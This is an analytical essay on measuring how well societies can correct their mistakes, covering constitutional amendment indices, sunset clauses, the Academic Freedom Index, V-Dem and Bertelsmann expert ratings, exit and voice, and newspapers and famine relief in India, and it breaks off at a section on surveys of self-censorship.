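Elkins and colleagues distinguish amendment, in which people follow the constitution's own procedure for changing it, from replacement, in which they adopt a new constitution without following that procedure. Replacement usually changes the text far more. Across 92 features of the texts, the correlation between constitutions before and after a year of amendments was 0.98, compared with 0.53 between new constitutions and the ones they replaced.

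They found that constitutions with flexible amendment procedures tended to last longer. Their explanation is that a ruler who wants to exceed the limits on his power can change those limits and keep the rest of the constitution if amendment is easy, but is more likely to discard the whole document if amendment is hard. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton credited easy amendment for the survival of Norway's constitution, which was then 200 years old. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years, although many of the others had been adopted less than 100 years earlier.

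The same explanation shows why survival should not be treated as success. A ruler who abolishes his own term limit by lawful amendment preserves the constitution but makes himself harder to remove. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, make the more general point that a long-lived constitution is not necessarily a good one.

### How hard constitutions are to change

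Several indices use the written rules for amending a constitution to estimate how easily a country could correct it. One, by Rafael La Porta and colleagues, adds a point for each hurdle, such as a referendum, approval by both houses of the legislature, or a majority of more than 66%.

Indices of how hard constitutions are to amend often disagree. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* (Albert 2022) reports that Donald Lutz's index ranks the United States hardest to amend, while Astrid Lorenz's ranks Belgium hardest. When Ginsburg and Melton compared the existing indices, only three pairs correlated above 0.5, and one pair correlated negatively.

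Tsebelis (2025), in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, suggests a reason. Countries can protect a constitution by requiring a large majority or by requiring several bodies to agree, and those that rely more on one often rely less on the other. Bulgaria requires three-quarters of a single chamber, while Ireland requires simple majorities in three separate votes. Bulgaria will therefore rank as more rigid on an index based mainly on the size of the majority, and Ireland on one that counts the votes.

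Some researchers have included the actual rate of amendment in their measures of how hard a constitution is to amend. Tsebelis objects that nobody can use such a measure to test whether difficult rules make amendments less frequent, because it already includes their frequency.

The formal amendment rule may also explain very little about how often constitutions change. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2014) found that it predicted change less well than "amendment culture", or shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, which they measured by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. Across 790 constitutions, the features of the formal procedure were never statistically significant, and larger required majorities were associated with more frequent amendment.

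Tsebelis disputes this. He found that most democracies keep the same amendment rules when they replace their constitutions. A country that rarely amended either its old constitution or its new one may therefore have had the same strict rules both times, so the measure of culture would partly measure the rules. He also objects to counting trivial and fundamental amendments equally.

His own analysis covers 103 democracies. He expected strict rules to make amendments rare and lenient rules to allow them without causing them, and the results fit. On his index of strictness, which runs from about 0.5 to 1.75, his model predicts amendments in about 37% of years at 0.5 and about 7% at 1.5. The rate of important amendments also varied much more among countries with lenient rules. He asked country specialists to judge which amendments were important, but his own team did so where nobody replied.

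If Tsebelis is right, a high score on an index of amendment difficulty can be a sign that a country will struggle to correct its constitution. A low score shows only that the rules would not prevent a correction.

Politics can also make the same rules much harder to satisfy. The United States amended its Constitution four times in less than a decade early in the twentieth century. Some members of Congress thought amending it was too easy and tried to make the procedure stricter. The majorities required are the same today, but the last amendment was in 1992. Albert calls the Constitution "constructively unamendable", meaning that people can amend it in theory but not in practice. He attributes this largely to partisan division, since an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

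A rule declared permanent can also be reversed. El Salvador's constitution declared its presidential term limits unamendable, but in 2025 the legislature voted to allow indefinite re-election. A measure based on the constitution's text would have rated the limits as permanent.

### Sunset and review clauses

Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution and law expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. A sunset clause applies this idea to a single law, which lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause is weaker because it only requires someone to examine the law again.

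The US Constitution had an unusual sunset clause that protected a terrible rule, but only until 1808. Before that year, Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people, and the rule could not be amended. Congress's ban took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed it.

If Freitas-Groff is right that policies persist because people forget them, sunset clauses address the cause by forcing legislators to look at them again. They also make a law expire if legislators do nothing, whereas an ordinary law would stay in force. In the worked example, this would reduce c.

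The evidence on how well sunset clauses work comes mostly from individual cases. The US ban on assault weapons began in 1994 and lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020.

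The Patriot Act also illustrates the risk that legislators will accept a law only because they expect it to be temporary, and then find it easier to renew than to give up. A divided legislature can make the opposite mistake and let a useful law lapse because nobody can gather the votes to keep it.

In Canada, a legislature can override certain constitutional rights for up to five years at a time, which is also the longest it can sit without an election. Voters therefore get a chance to remove the people responsible before the override comes up for renewal, although a new majority can renew it.

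A sunset clause ends a law but does not undo what people did while it was in force. Letting a logging permit expire does not bring back the forest, and a government cannot recall an AI model that people have already downloaded.

### Measuring reversibility

The most direct indicator would be how much time, money and effort it takes to undo a decision. Legal procedure is only part of this. The states ratified the repeal of Prohibition less than ten months after Congress proposed it in February 1933, but assembling the votes for repeal had taken 13 years. A useful measure would therefore start from when most people turned against a policy, which requires regular opinion polls. It would also have to include decisions nobody has managed to reverse. People tend to undo the easy ones first, so an average of completed reversals would make a society look more flexible than it is.

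Another possible indicator is the share of major decisions that have a review date. Researchers could count review dates in published laws, but a government could raise its score by adding them to laws it never intends to reconsider. The measure would be more informative alongside the share of reviews that led the government to change or end a law. Even then, a government might renew every law because its laws are excellent or because its reviews are meaningless.

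A country's repeal rate doesn't show what share of its mistakes it corrects. Suppose one country passes 100 laws, 5 of which are mistakes, and repeals all 5. Another passes 100 laws, 50 of which are mistakes, and repeals 5 of those 50. Both have a repeal rate of 5%, but the first country corrects all its mistakes and the second corrects a tenth of them. A high rate can also be misleading if each new government simply cancels what the last one did.

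Freitas-Groff's method avoids some of this ambiguity because it doesn't require anyone to decide which laws were mistakes. If current opinion determined which policies were in force, those that barely passed long ago would be no more common today than those that barely failed. The gap between the two is therefore a rough measure of how much old decisions still bind people regardless of what they want now. Researchers can calculate it only where there have been many close votes and honest counts, which rules out most dictatorships.

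## Expert ratings of academic freedom

Before people can repeal a harmful law, someone has to notice the harm, and scholars often do. Academic freedom, the freedom to research, teach and publish without outside interference, therefore helps a society notice its mistakes. Researchers can estimate it even in dictatorships, where they cannot compare close referendums, because they ask experts.

The most detailed measure is the Academic Freedom Index, which V-Dem and Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) in Germany update every year. It covers academic freedom in practice, regardless of legal guarantees.

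### The five questions

Specialists on each country answer five questions, each on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Indicator | What the experts judge |
|---|---|
| Freedom to research and teach | Whether scholars can choose their topics and course content without interference or pressure to censor themselves |
| Freedom of academic exchange and dissemination | Whether scholars can get research material, attend conferences, publish, and explain their findings to the public |
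| Institutional autonomy | Whether universities control their own government, finances and policies on teaching and research |
| Campus integrity | Whether campuses and online teaching platforms are free from politically motivated surveillance and intimidation |
| Freedom of academic and cultural expression | Whether public authorities tolerate scholars and artists who address political issues |

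*Supplementary Appendix for Quality Assessment of the Academic Freedom Index* (Lott and Spannagel, 2024) reproduces the written description of each score. For freedom to research and teach, 4 means no interference, 2 means occasional interference, 1 means consistent interference in some disciplines, and 0 means consistent interference in all of them. A government that always blocks research in political science but never interferes in chemistry could therefore score lower than one that interferes occasionally in every field. This makes sense for an indicator of correctability, because a ban on one discipline can hide a whole class of mistakes.

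### Strict and lenient raters

Two experts who know the same facts may disagree about whether interference is "occasional" or "rare". *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how V-Dem adjusts for this. One tool is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented country that experts everywhere can rate.

Suppose Anna is a stricter rater than Ben. They both read a vignette in which academics choose their own topics but officials look closely at courses on sensitive subjects. Anna gives it a 2 and Ben a 3. Anna then gives a real country a 2, and Ben gives a different country a 3. Ben's country has the higher raw score, but the vignette ratings suggest that Anna's 2 and Ben's 3 mean about the same thing, so the two countries may be equally free.

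V-Dem uses a Bayesian item response model to adjust for differences in how thousands of raters use the rating scale. The model assumes that each country has a true level of freedom that nobody observes exactly, and that each rater has personal cutoffs between one score and the next. Suppose Anna gives a 2 to any level between 0 and 1 on the model's underlying scale. Ben gives a 2 to levels between −0.7 and 0.3, and a 3 to levels between 0.3 and 1.3. If they rate the same country without error, a 2 from Anna and a 3 from Ben place it between 0.3 and 1. If Ben later lowers his score to 2 while Anna keeps hers, the country's level of freedom has fallen to between 0 and 0.3.

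Real raters make mistakes, so the model works with probabilities. If z is the country's true level and σ is the typical size of a rater's errors, the chance that the rater gives score k is

Pr(score = k) = F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

where τₖ₋₁ and τₖ are the rater's lower and upper cutoffs for that score, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, for example a normal distribution. If the true level is 0.6, a careful rater with Anna's cutoffs and a σ of 0.5 will give a 2 about 67% of the time. An erratic rater with the same cutoffs and a σ of 2 will do so only about 20% of the time. The erratic rater's scores are weaker evidence about the country, so the model gives them less weight.

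The model estimates the true levels, the cutoffs and the errors together, using only the experts' scores. For each country and year, it produces a best estimate and an uncertainty interval, which is a range of plausible values.

The adjustment works best within a country, where several experts rate the same years. Most experts rate only one country, so comparisons between countries depend on the vignettes and on the few experts who also rate a second country. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that where these links are sparse, the model cannot detect or correct differences in standards. A country could therefore score much too high if its scholars have grown so used to censorship that they no longer think of it as interference, and few of them rate other countries.

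A second model combines the five indicators into an index from 0 to 1, assuming that they all reflect a single underlying condition. Lott and Spannagel compare this index with a plain average and with a version that multiplies autonomy by the average of the other four indicators. The choice can matter a good deal for a country with uneven scores. A country that scored 1 for autonomy and 3 for everything else would get 65% of the maximum from the average, but only 19% from the multiplied version. Multiplying makes sense if scholars cannot be free without autonomous universities, but that claim is disputed. Reading the five indicators separately is a better way to find a society's weakest point.

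### How good the ratings are

Lott and Spannagel have both worked on the index, but they checked it in detail and some of their results are unfavorable. In their statistical model, experts disagree most about countries near the middle of the scale, at an index score of about 0.44, and least about the freest countries. Women gave slightly lower ratings than men, and experts living in a country gave slightly higher ratings than outsiders. The experts' own support for democracy or free markets made no significant difference.

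About ten experts rate the average country each year, so one eccentric rater cannot distort its score much. The scores also correlate at 0.85 with a separate rating by the American organisation Freedom House, although that rating covers schools as well as universities.

Ignoring the uncertainty intervals can produce false findings. The political scientist Lars Pelke found that countries with middling academic freedom were the most likely to begin sliding towards autocracy. Lott and Spannagel repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time drawing scores at random from within their uncertainty intervals, and the pattern disappeared. This removes one reason to use a middling score as an early warning of autocracy.

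### The 2026 update

The 2026 update covers 179 countries and territories up to the end of 2025 and draws on 2,357 experts. Between 2015 and 2025, academic freedom fell in 50 countries and rose in nine. A change counted only if it was at least 0.1 on the index and the uncertainty intervals for the two years did not overlap. Germany and Austria met the second condition, but their declines were less than 0.1.

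The overlap test is stricter when the intervals are wider. If the two scores have independent errors of equal size and each interval extends one standard error either way, a country with no real change would pass about 16% of the time. With 95% intervals, it would pass less than 1% of the time. Random errors would produce about as many apparent rises as falls, so they cannot explain a split of 50 to nine. Growing pessimism among experts could explain the split, but researchers who looked for such pessimism in V-Dem's ratings of elections found no sign of it.

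Declines outnumbered improvements on all five indicators.

| Indicator | Countries down | Countries up |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to research and teach | 51 | 13 |
| Campus integrity | 51 | 11 |
| Freedom of academic exchange and dissemination | 47 | 11 |
| Freedom of academic and cultural expression | 46 | 16 |
| Institutional autonomy | 43 | 11 |

A country whose ratings improve may still have little academic freedom. Bahrain's ratings improved, for example, but it is still in the lowest fifth.

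Comparing scores from an old edition of the index with those from a new one can be misleading. Experts may revise their earlier scores, and new experts may rate past years, so every update recalculates the whole series. A country's published score for 2020 can therefore differ between editions.

### The fall in the United States

The sharpest recent change is the fall in American universities' autonomy. FAU's *The Autonomy of Universities in the USA Falls Far Behind Peer Group* scores it at 3.3 in 2019, 2.4 in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025. On the experts' scale, 3 means outsiders have only rare and minimal influence on a university's decisions, and 2 means they interfere moderately. Autonomy also fell in Hungary, India and Türkiye, but more gradually.

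The index team attributes the early part of the fall to state governments, mostly to officials aligned with Donald Trump's MAGA movement. In 2025 the federal government added much stronger pressure. It froze or ended thousands of research grants, made funding conditional on meeting its demands, and tried to politicise accreditation, the process that certifies universities. BUILA's *Academic freedom shrinking in US and India, new report warns* describes a proposed "compact" that the White House sent to nine leading universities. Universities that agreed to limit international students to 15% of undergraduates and to stop considering race and sex in hiring, among other measures, would get benefits such as access to federal student loans.

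Many of the experts are academics, and those in the United States were rating a conflict that could affect their own jobs. Comparisons of local and outside experts have found some differences in the American ratings, but no general tendency for the two groups to diverge when academic freedom comes under pressure. The frozen grants and the government's demands are also publicly documented. Autonomy almost certainly fell, but exactly how far is a judgment that later updates may revise.

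American universities relied heavily on federal money in 2019 too, when their score was 3.3. Under the experts' instructions, government funding does not count against universities as long as they stay in charge of their own decisions. The score therefore recorded that the government was not using its money to control them, but did not measure how easily it could start doing so. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about lock-in, because a high score can depend on the restraint of whoever is in power.

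Courts have resisted some of the pressure. They rejected the government's attempt to cap what research grants pay towards universities' overheads, and the index team reports that court rulings led to the reinstatement of most of the grant applications that officials had rejected.

### Whether autonomy protects scholars

The index team argues that autonomous universities protect the people who work in them. A university that chooses its own leaders and staff can shelter a scholar whose findings embarrass the government. If the government controls appointments and budgets, it can get rid of that scholar without passing a censorship law. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court similarly reasoned in 1973 that individual academic freedom would be illusory if universities had too little autonomy.

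The team's evidence is a correlation of 0.91 between institutional autonomy and freedom to research and teach, calculated from averages for 179 countries from 2000 to 2025. But the two ratings come largely from the same people. In an earlier version of the data, of the about 1,130 experts who had rated either, 1,127 had rated both. An expert who is too harsh on one question may be too harsh on the other. Lott and Spannagel found that experts' errors on the two questions correlated at 0.57 in the raw scores and 0.19 after the model's adjustments. They advise researchers to be cautious when using one of these ratings to explain another.

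Errors of this kind probably did not create the result. If they are unrelated to the true levels of freedom, errors that correlate at 0.19, or even 0.57, would lower a true correlation of 0.91. But this method measures each expert's error against the average of all the experts, so it cannot detect a mistake that all of a country's experts share.

A bigger problem is that the two questions overlap. When an education ministry writes the curriculum, it takes a decision away from the university and stops scholars from choosing what to teach. This lowers both scores, so some of the correlation between them follows from the definitions.

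Even if university autonomy and scholars' freedom were measured completely separately, a correlation between them would not show that autonomy protects scholars. Dictators tend to control universities and also to punish individual scholars, which would link the two even if neither affected the other. A more informative test is whether scholars lose their freedom after their universities lose autonomy, and whether they keep it where autonomy survives. Autonomy is not always enough to protect them. Over the ten years, freedom to research and teach fell in 51 countries and autonomy in only 43, so in at least eight countries scholars lost freedom without a comparable loss of autonomy.

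The political scientist Pippa Norris describes an opposing view, in which the main threat comes from inside universities. On this view, liberal opinions dominate many universities, and scholars who disagree keep quiet to protect their careers and reputations. University autonomy could make this worse by protecting the majority from outside criticism. The index team answers that if autonomy suppressed individual freedom, scholars would be less free in countries where universities have more autonomy, but in the data they are freer.

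This answer is evidence against the claim that autonomy usually does more harm than good, but it doesn't show whether autonomous universities also enforce conformity. Scores differ between countries mainly because some governments interfere more than others, and this could easily hide a smaller effect of pressure from colleagues. The questions also give such pressure little weight. Experts count it as a restriction when university managers impose a research agenda, but not when scholars freely set their own research priorities and quality standards. A hiring committee that rejected every conservative applicant as a poor scholar might not affect the score at all. Surveys that ask scholars directly whether they hide their opinions are a better test of conformity.

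### Counting attacks and reading constitutions

Researchers can count individual attacks instead of asking experts for an overall judgment. *Free to Think 2026* (2026), the annual report of the international academic rights organisation Scholars at Risk, analyses 382 attacks on scholars, students and universities. *“Direct Repression” of Academics on the Rise, Report Finds* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that these occurred in 59 countries and territories in the year to June 2026, compared with 395 attacks in 49 the year before. Carleton University's *Scholars at Risk Free to Think 2024 Report* gives the total for the 2024 edition as 391 attacks in 51 countries.

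An account of a reported attack is much easier to check than an expert score of 1.7, and its details let readers judge for themselves whether the event counts as an attack. Luckhurst describes how the University of Arkansas withdrew its offer to make Emily Suski dean of its law school after elected officials objected to her support for a legal brief on transgender athletes. In India, Banaras Hindu University cancelled a lecture by the scholar Kedar Mishra because the government opposed it.

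The totals are much less useful. They barely changed over three years in which the rating of American autonomy fell steeply. They also don't measure scale, since the same reports cover a cancelled lecture and a police crackdown in Bangladesh that killed up to 1,400 people. The totals also depend on what is counted. For the year with 395 attacks, CAUT's *Academic freedom under threat around the world* gives 328 verified incidents and notes that one incident may involve several types of conduct.

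Monitors also miss attacks. A speaker quoted by GCPEA, a coalition that monitors attacks on education, says information blackouts and reduced humanitarian access are causing growing gaps in monitoring. A low count may also reflect fear, as with reports of torture. If every scholar in a country avoids forbidden topics, there may be nobody to arrest. Experts can take this into account because the questions they answer cover self-censorship.

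Agreement between the index and the Scholars at Risk network is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two were independent. *Free Universities*, by Kinzelbach, Saliba and colleagues (2020), lists the network among the organisations that created the index, and the index team cites the network's reports in its account of the United States.

Legal codings record whether a constitution protects academic freedom or university autonomy. Constitutional protections for university autonomy are widespread in Central Asia, yet all five countries there are in the lower half of the index, and Tajikistan and Turkmenistan are in the bottom tenth. The experts' rating of university autonomy in the United States fell by almost half between 2019 and 2025, although the text of the US Constitution did not change.

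### What the ratings leave out

The index measures freedom from interference, not the ability to do research. Experts should lower a score if a government cuts funding to punish scholars, but not if it never had the money to fund them. Vanuatu and Seychelles are in the top tenth, while the United Kingdom is barely in the top half. Scholars in Vanuatu may well face less interference, but the United Kingdom has far more people and equipment for finding mistakes. A measure of how well a society detects errors would have to combine freedom with capacity, since scholars who lack either may miss a great deal.

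The index also largely leaves out research outside universities. Experts count business pressure on universities, but none of the five questions covers companies' own laboratories. A country's score would not change if a company forbade its scientists to publish evidence that its product is dangerous. Tobacco companies hid much of what their own researchers knew about smoking. The index likewise omits research inside companies that develop advanced AI, whose employees may be the first to learn of a problem with it.

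Research that nobody begins is the hardest loss to measure. An expert may know of a colleague who dropped a project under pressure, but is unlikely to know about a student who chose a safer subject, or a question that no one in the country thought to ask. Researchers could look for some of these losses by comparing the topics of grant applications and doctoral theses before and after a crackdown, or with those in similar countries. The before-and-after comparison would miss a topic that had been forbidden for generations, because there would be no earlier record of it.

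## Expert ratings of dissent, exit and policy learning

People who notice that something is wrong can complain or leave. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called complaining "voice" and leaving "exit", and treated both as signals that a firm, an organisation or a country is getting worse. Exit is a vague signal, because a company that loses customers may not know why they left. Voice gives more detail, but it takes effort and, in many countries, courage.

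Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. One of Hirschman's examples was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained most loudly had switched, and the managers could do without them because the government covered the railway's losses. Rulers can take advantage of this by encouraging their critics to go into exile, as Hirschman noted Latin American governments had long done. But the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, since people who might leave are harder to ignore.

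Exit weakens voice only where voice had some chance of working. Heins (2020) quotes Hirschman, himself an exile, recalling that most young Jews left Germany in the years after Hitler took power and that the community they left behind was severely weakened. Hirschman added that effective protest was no longer possible whether people left or stayed.

### East Germany in 1989

For most of East Germany's history, people unhappy with the regime left much more often than they protested. About three million people moved to the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, probably including many who would otherwise have organised opposition. In 1989 tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary after it opened its border with Austria, and this time protest grew as people left. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), Hirschman describes how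 mass flight and growing demonstrations together brought down the regime.

Emigration can encourage protest by showing people who have hidden their discontent how many others share it. It can also discourage protest by removing friends and colleagues who would have taken part together. *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff 2006) develops a theory of how exit affects collective action. If both effects are real, a moderate outflow could strengthen criticism and a very large one could weaken it, so emigration figures alone are a poor guide to whether a government will hear more complaints.

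East Germany was also unusual because its citizens could move to a larger, richer neighboring country where people spoke their language and the government treated them as citizens.

### Rating the freedom to object

V-Dem, which produces the academic freedom ratings, also asks its experts about voice and exit more generally. Five of its ratings are especially relevant.

| Rating | What the experts judge | Lowest score | Highest score |
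|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of discussion (separate ratings for men and women) | Whether people can talk openly about politics at home and in public | 0: the authorities punish it harshly | 4: no restrictions |
| Respect for counterarguments | How political leaders treat objections to important policy changes | 0: they forbid or punish them | 5: they value them and often change their position |
| Range of consultation | How widely leaders consult before important policy changes | 0: a leader or tiny group decides alone | 5: they consult nearly all parties and sectors of society |
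| Legislative investigation in practice | Whether the legislature would investigate wrongdoing by the executive and reach an unfavourable conclusion | 0: extremely unlikely | 4: certain or nearly certain |
| Freedom of foreign movement | Whether citizens can travel abroad and emigrate | 0: the authorities rarely let them leave | 4: no restrictions |

The question about investigations is well designed because experts judge what would happen if the executive broke the law. A legislature might hold no investigations because the executive is honest or because its members are afraid, and a count of investigations would be zero in both cases. However, the experts' answers are harder to check than a count because they concern a hypothetical situation.

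The rating of respect for counterarguments combines how leaders treat objections with whether they change their position. On the full scale, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Respect for counterarguments (central estimate)* (2026), leaders get a 2 if they acknowledge objections but disparage them or the people who make them, and a 4 if they explicitly value objections but mostly reject them. Only a 5 requires them to change their position frequently. A president who insults critics but quietly adopts their proposals could therefore score lower than one who thanks critics and does nothing, even though the first is correcting more mistakes. The insults may, however, discourage people from speaking up later.

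WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026) reports that freedom of expression declined in 44 countries in 2025, more than for any other democratic right that V-Dem measures.

### Scoring what governments learn

A government can allow criticism without learning from it. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung rates learning directly in its Bertelsmann Transformation Index (BTI). The index covers 137 countries that have more than a million people and have not fully consolidated democracy and a market economy, so it does not rate the United States or Sweden.

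Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Codebook for Country Assessments* (2024) uses the question "How innovative and flexible is the government?" for its "policy learning" item. Experts answer on a scale from 1 to 10, and four of the scores have written descriptions.

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 10 | The government is very good at complex learning, acts flexibly and replaces failed policies with innovative ones |
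| 7 | It can generally learn, but its flexibility is limited and the lessons affect its routines inconsistently |
| 4 | It shows little willingness or ability to learn, and enforces its policies rigidly |
| 1 | It shows no willingness or ability to learn |

The instructions define learning broadly. It includes changes in the basic beliefs behind a policy and can come from evaluating past efforts, studying other countries or consulting experts. Raters are instructed to give a lower score if a government uses what it learns to stay in power or reward its supporters.

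For the BTI, one expert writes a report on each country and scores the country. A second expert reviews the report anonymously and gives separate scores. A small group of regional coordinators and board members then discusses the scores and adjusts them so that countries are comparable, a step for which V-Dem uses a statistical model. The BTI also asks experts to compare their scores with those in earlier editions, which probably makes the scores more consistent but slower to reflect a sudden change.

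The 2026 edition describes conditions in January 2025. Besides policy learning, the table below includes two related items, public consultation (civil society's access to policymaking) and reconciliation (how leaders deal with past injustices).

| Country | Policy learning | Public consultation | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Singapore | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| China | 6 | 3 | 4 |

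Taiwan shows how voice can lead to correction. After English teachers criticised a plan to teach some school subjects in English, in November 2024 the education ministry limited English-only teaching to English lessons (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2026). That year the legislature also made it harder for the Constitutional Court to issue rulings, which could weaken an important way of correcting the legislature. The policy learning item concerns the government, so it may not reflect a change like this.

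Singapore's score of 9 is harder to interpret. The government used its experience of SARS in 2003 to respond quickly to COVID-19, and it regularly takes advice from academics and financial experts. But Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026* (2026) report on Singapore also criticises the government for pursuing goals that preserve its power, and concludes that its projects cannot be considered proof of learning. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the score, given the instruction to mark such learning down.

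The report also describes a problem that Singapore's skilled officials may be unable to fix. In one survey, almost 60% of Malays and 56% of Indians reported discriminatory treatment at work, but the law penalises public debate about race, so the report considers the problem unlikely to be resolved soon. Donald Low and Cherian George, two prominent academics who argued for a broader safety net and higher taxes on wealth, have moved abroad, which leaves fewer people to complain, as happened when customers left the Nigerian railway.

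China once learned a good deal from local experiments, such as the regional carbon trading trials it ran before launching a national market in 2021. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) report on China, such experiments have become rarer under Xi Jinping because local officials fear punishment. Leaders rarely admit that a policy has failed, and instead introduce a new one to counteract it. This corrects some mistakes but makes it harder for others to learn what went wrong.

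Singapore and China both score higher for policy learning than for reconciliation, which suggests that their governments are better at correcting practical mistakes than moral ones. That combination raises the risk of lock-in, because practical success could help a government with flawed values to last.

Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that democracies are more willing to learn, and that 31 of the 35 states with good or very good governance are democracies. But its definition of good governance includes agreement among political leaders that democracy is a long-term goal. This favors democracies by definition, so the figure is weak evidence that freedom makes states better at correcting their mistakes.

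Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Global Findings* (2026) names Brazil, Poland, Bangladesh and Guatemala among the countries where policy learning and other aspects of governance improved. All four had recently changed their leaders. The policy learning score measures how well the current government learns, but the ability to replace a government that does not learn may matter more for correcting mistakes.

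### Newspapers and famine relief

A better test would compare press freedom with something measured separately, such as famine relief. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1981 that India was unlikely to have a famine because newspapers would report mass starvation and force the government to act. He later extended the argument to all functioning democracies with a free press.

India offers some support. After 1880, British administrators wrote detailed codes for recognising and relieving famine, but the codes did not prevent major famines in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943. Independent India kept the basic approach and has had no major famine. In China, between 16.5 and 29.5 million people died in the famine of 1958–61, when officials exaggerated harvests and no free newspaper could contradict them. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the press, because much else differed, including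 transport, food imports and the policies that caused the shortages.

Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, made a more careful comparison, using 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. They asked whether state governments responded more strongly to the same shock when more people read newspapers. They measured circulation as the average number of copies that publishers sold or gave away per publishing day, divided by population. In simplified form, their model is

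gᵢₜ = αᵢ + βₜ + δsᵢₜ + γ(sᵢₜ × zᵢₜ) + φzᵢₜ + uᵢₜ

where g is the relief that state i provides in year t, s measures the shock, z is newspaper circulation and u is everything the model leaves out. The terms α and β remove lasting differences between states and events that affected every state in the same year. The important term is γ, which shows whether the response to a shock depends on circulation.

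When food production fell by 10%, a state with median circulation increased its public distribution of food by 1%, while a state at the 75th percentile increased it by 2.28%. States with higher circulation also spent more on disaster relief for a given amount of flood damage. State income had no detectable effect on either kind of relief.

A 2.28% increase in public distribution would have replaced only about 2% of the grain lost in a 10% fall in food production, because production per person in the average state was about 11 times as large as public distribution. Distribution can still save lives if it reaches the hungriest people, but Besley and Burgess measured what governments provided, not how many people survived.

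Besley and Burgess also found that higher circulation was associated with more relief overall. A 1% rise in circulation was associated with 2.4% more food distribution and 5.5% more disaster spending. These figures cannot be extrapolated to large differences between states. Kerala, for example, had about twice West Bengal's circulation per person but distributed only about a third more food.

Something else, such as growing political awareness, might have increased both newspaper reading and relief, but two results make this less likely. First, circulation had a significant effect only for newspapers in regional languages, not for those in English or Hindi. This fits the theory, because regional papers were more likely to cover local disasters and poor people were more likely to be able to read them. Second, fewer people read newspapers where parties owned more of the titles, so Besley and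 Burgess used ownership to predict circulation, and the predicted circulation was still linked to relief. But this method works only if ownership affects relief solely through circulation, and parties that own newspapers may influence relief in other ways. Kerala could also be driving some of the results, since it had the highest circulation, the most food distribution and the closest political competition.

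Their theory explains why a newspaper might matter even to a selfish politician. Voters cannot see how hard the government is working, so news of its efforts wins votes. A politician who is certain to win or lose has no such incentive. In the data, states with higher turnout and closer party competition responded more strongly to shocks, although the result for competition was weaker for floods.

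This kind of correction therefore depends on the victims being able to vote, or on voters caring about them. It is less likely to help prisoners, foreigners, animals or future generations. It also works best for sudden disasters. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths about every eight years than the Chinese famine had caused. Indian newspapers were free to report chronic hunger, but it was less newsworthy than a famine.

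Critics of Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies also point to deadly food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. His defenders can reply that these were not famines or that democracy was not functioning properly. The second reply makes the claim impossible to disprove if a famine alone is taken as proof that a democracy was not functioning.

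Besley and Burgess provide reasonable evidence that newspapers help governments correct visible and urgent mistakes. But they compared places with more and fewer newspaper readers in a country whose press was already fairly free, so they did not test whether a higher V-Dem rating for free discussion leads to better correction.

### Measuring exit

Emigration counts have the same weakness as counts of reported errors. Emigration may be low because people are content or because guards will shoot anyone who tries to leave. Emigration from East Germany fell sharply after 1961 because the government had built the Berlin Wall.

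V-Dem's rating of foreign movement avoids this problem by measuring whether the authorities let people leave. But people also need money and often a visa. Suppose 90% of citizens may legally leave, 30% of those can afford to, and 20% of that smaller group can get a visa. Only about 5% of citizens could leave, even though the government restricts just 10%. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to leave any country, but no general right to enter another.

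A fuller measure of people's ability to leave a country would include the cost of a passport and travel, the property and pensions that emigrants lose, and the number of countries that would admit them. It would also include whether the people who could leave were mostly rich and educated, since their departure might weaken dissent at home.

Exit also offers less protection if governments pursue people abroad. Freedom House records physical attacks on exiles, including killings, kidnappings and forced returns. This count misses threats against relatives at home and, like a count of attacks on scholars, can be low because people are already afraid to speak.

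Even free and safe exit does little to correct a fault that every destination shares. Hirschman described how competing firms can lose dissatisfied customers to each other without improving. If two firms each have 1,000 customers, and 100 people a year leave each firm for the other, neither loses any business. Similarly, someone who thinks factory farming is a moral catastrophe can move abroad, but will find it in almost every country that could take them in.

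Under a single world government, citizens might be free to live anywhere on Earth, and experts could give every region a 4 for foreign movement, but no one could move to a place that government didn't rule. The government could still learn from where people moved if regions could make very different laws, so a measure of exit would have to include how much regions differ as well as how easily people can travel between them.

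## Surveys of self-censorship and hidden opinions

People who can neither leave a country nor safely complain about it can protect themselves by withholding their opinions, which is self-censorship, or by stating opinions they do not hold, which the economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification. Both hide mistakes from the people who could correct them. Experts can judge how harshly a government punishes speech, but they cannot easily see how many people hide their opinions, so researchers also survey the public.

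### Asking Americans

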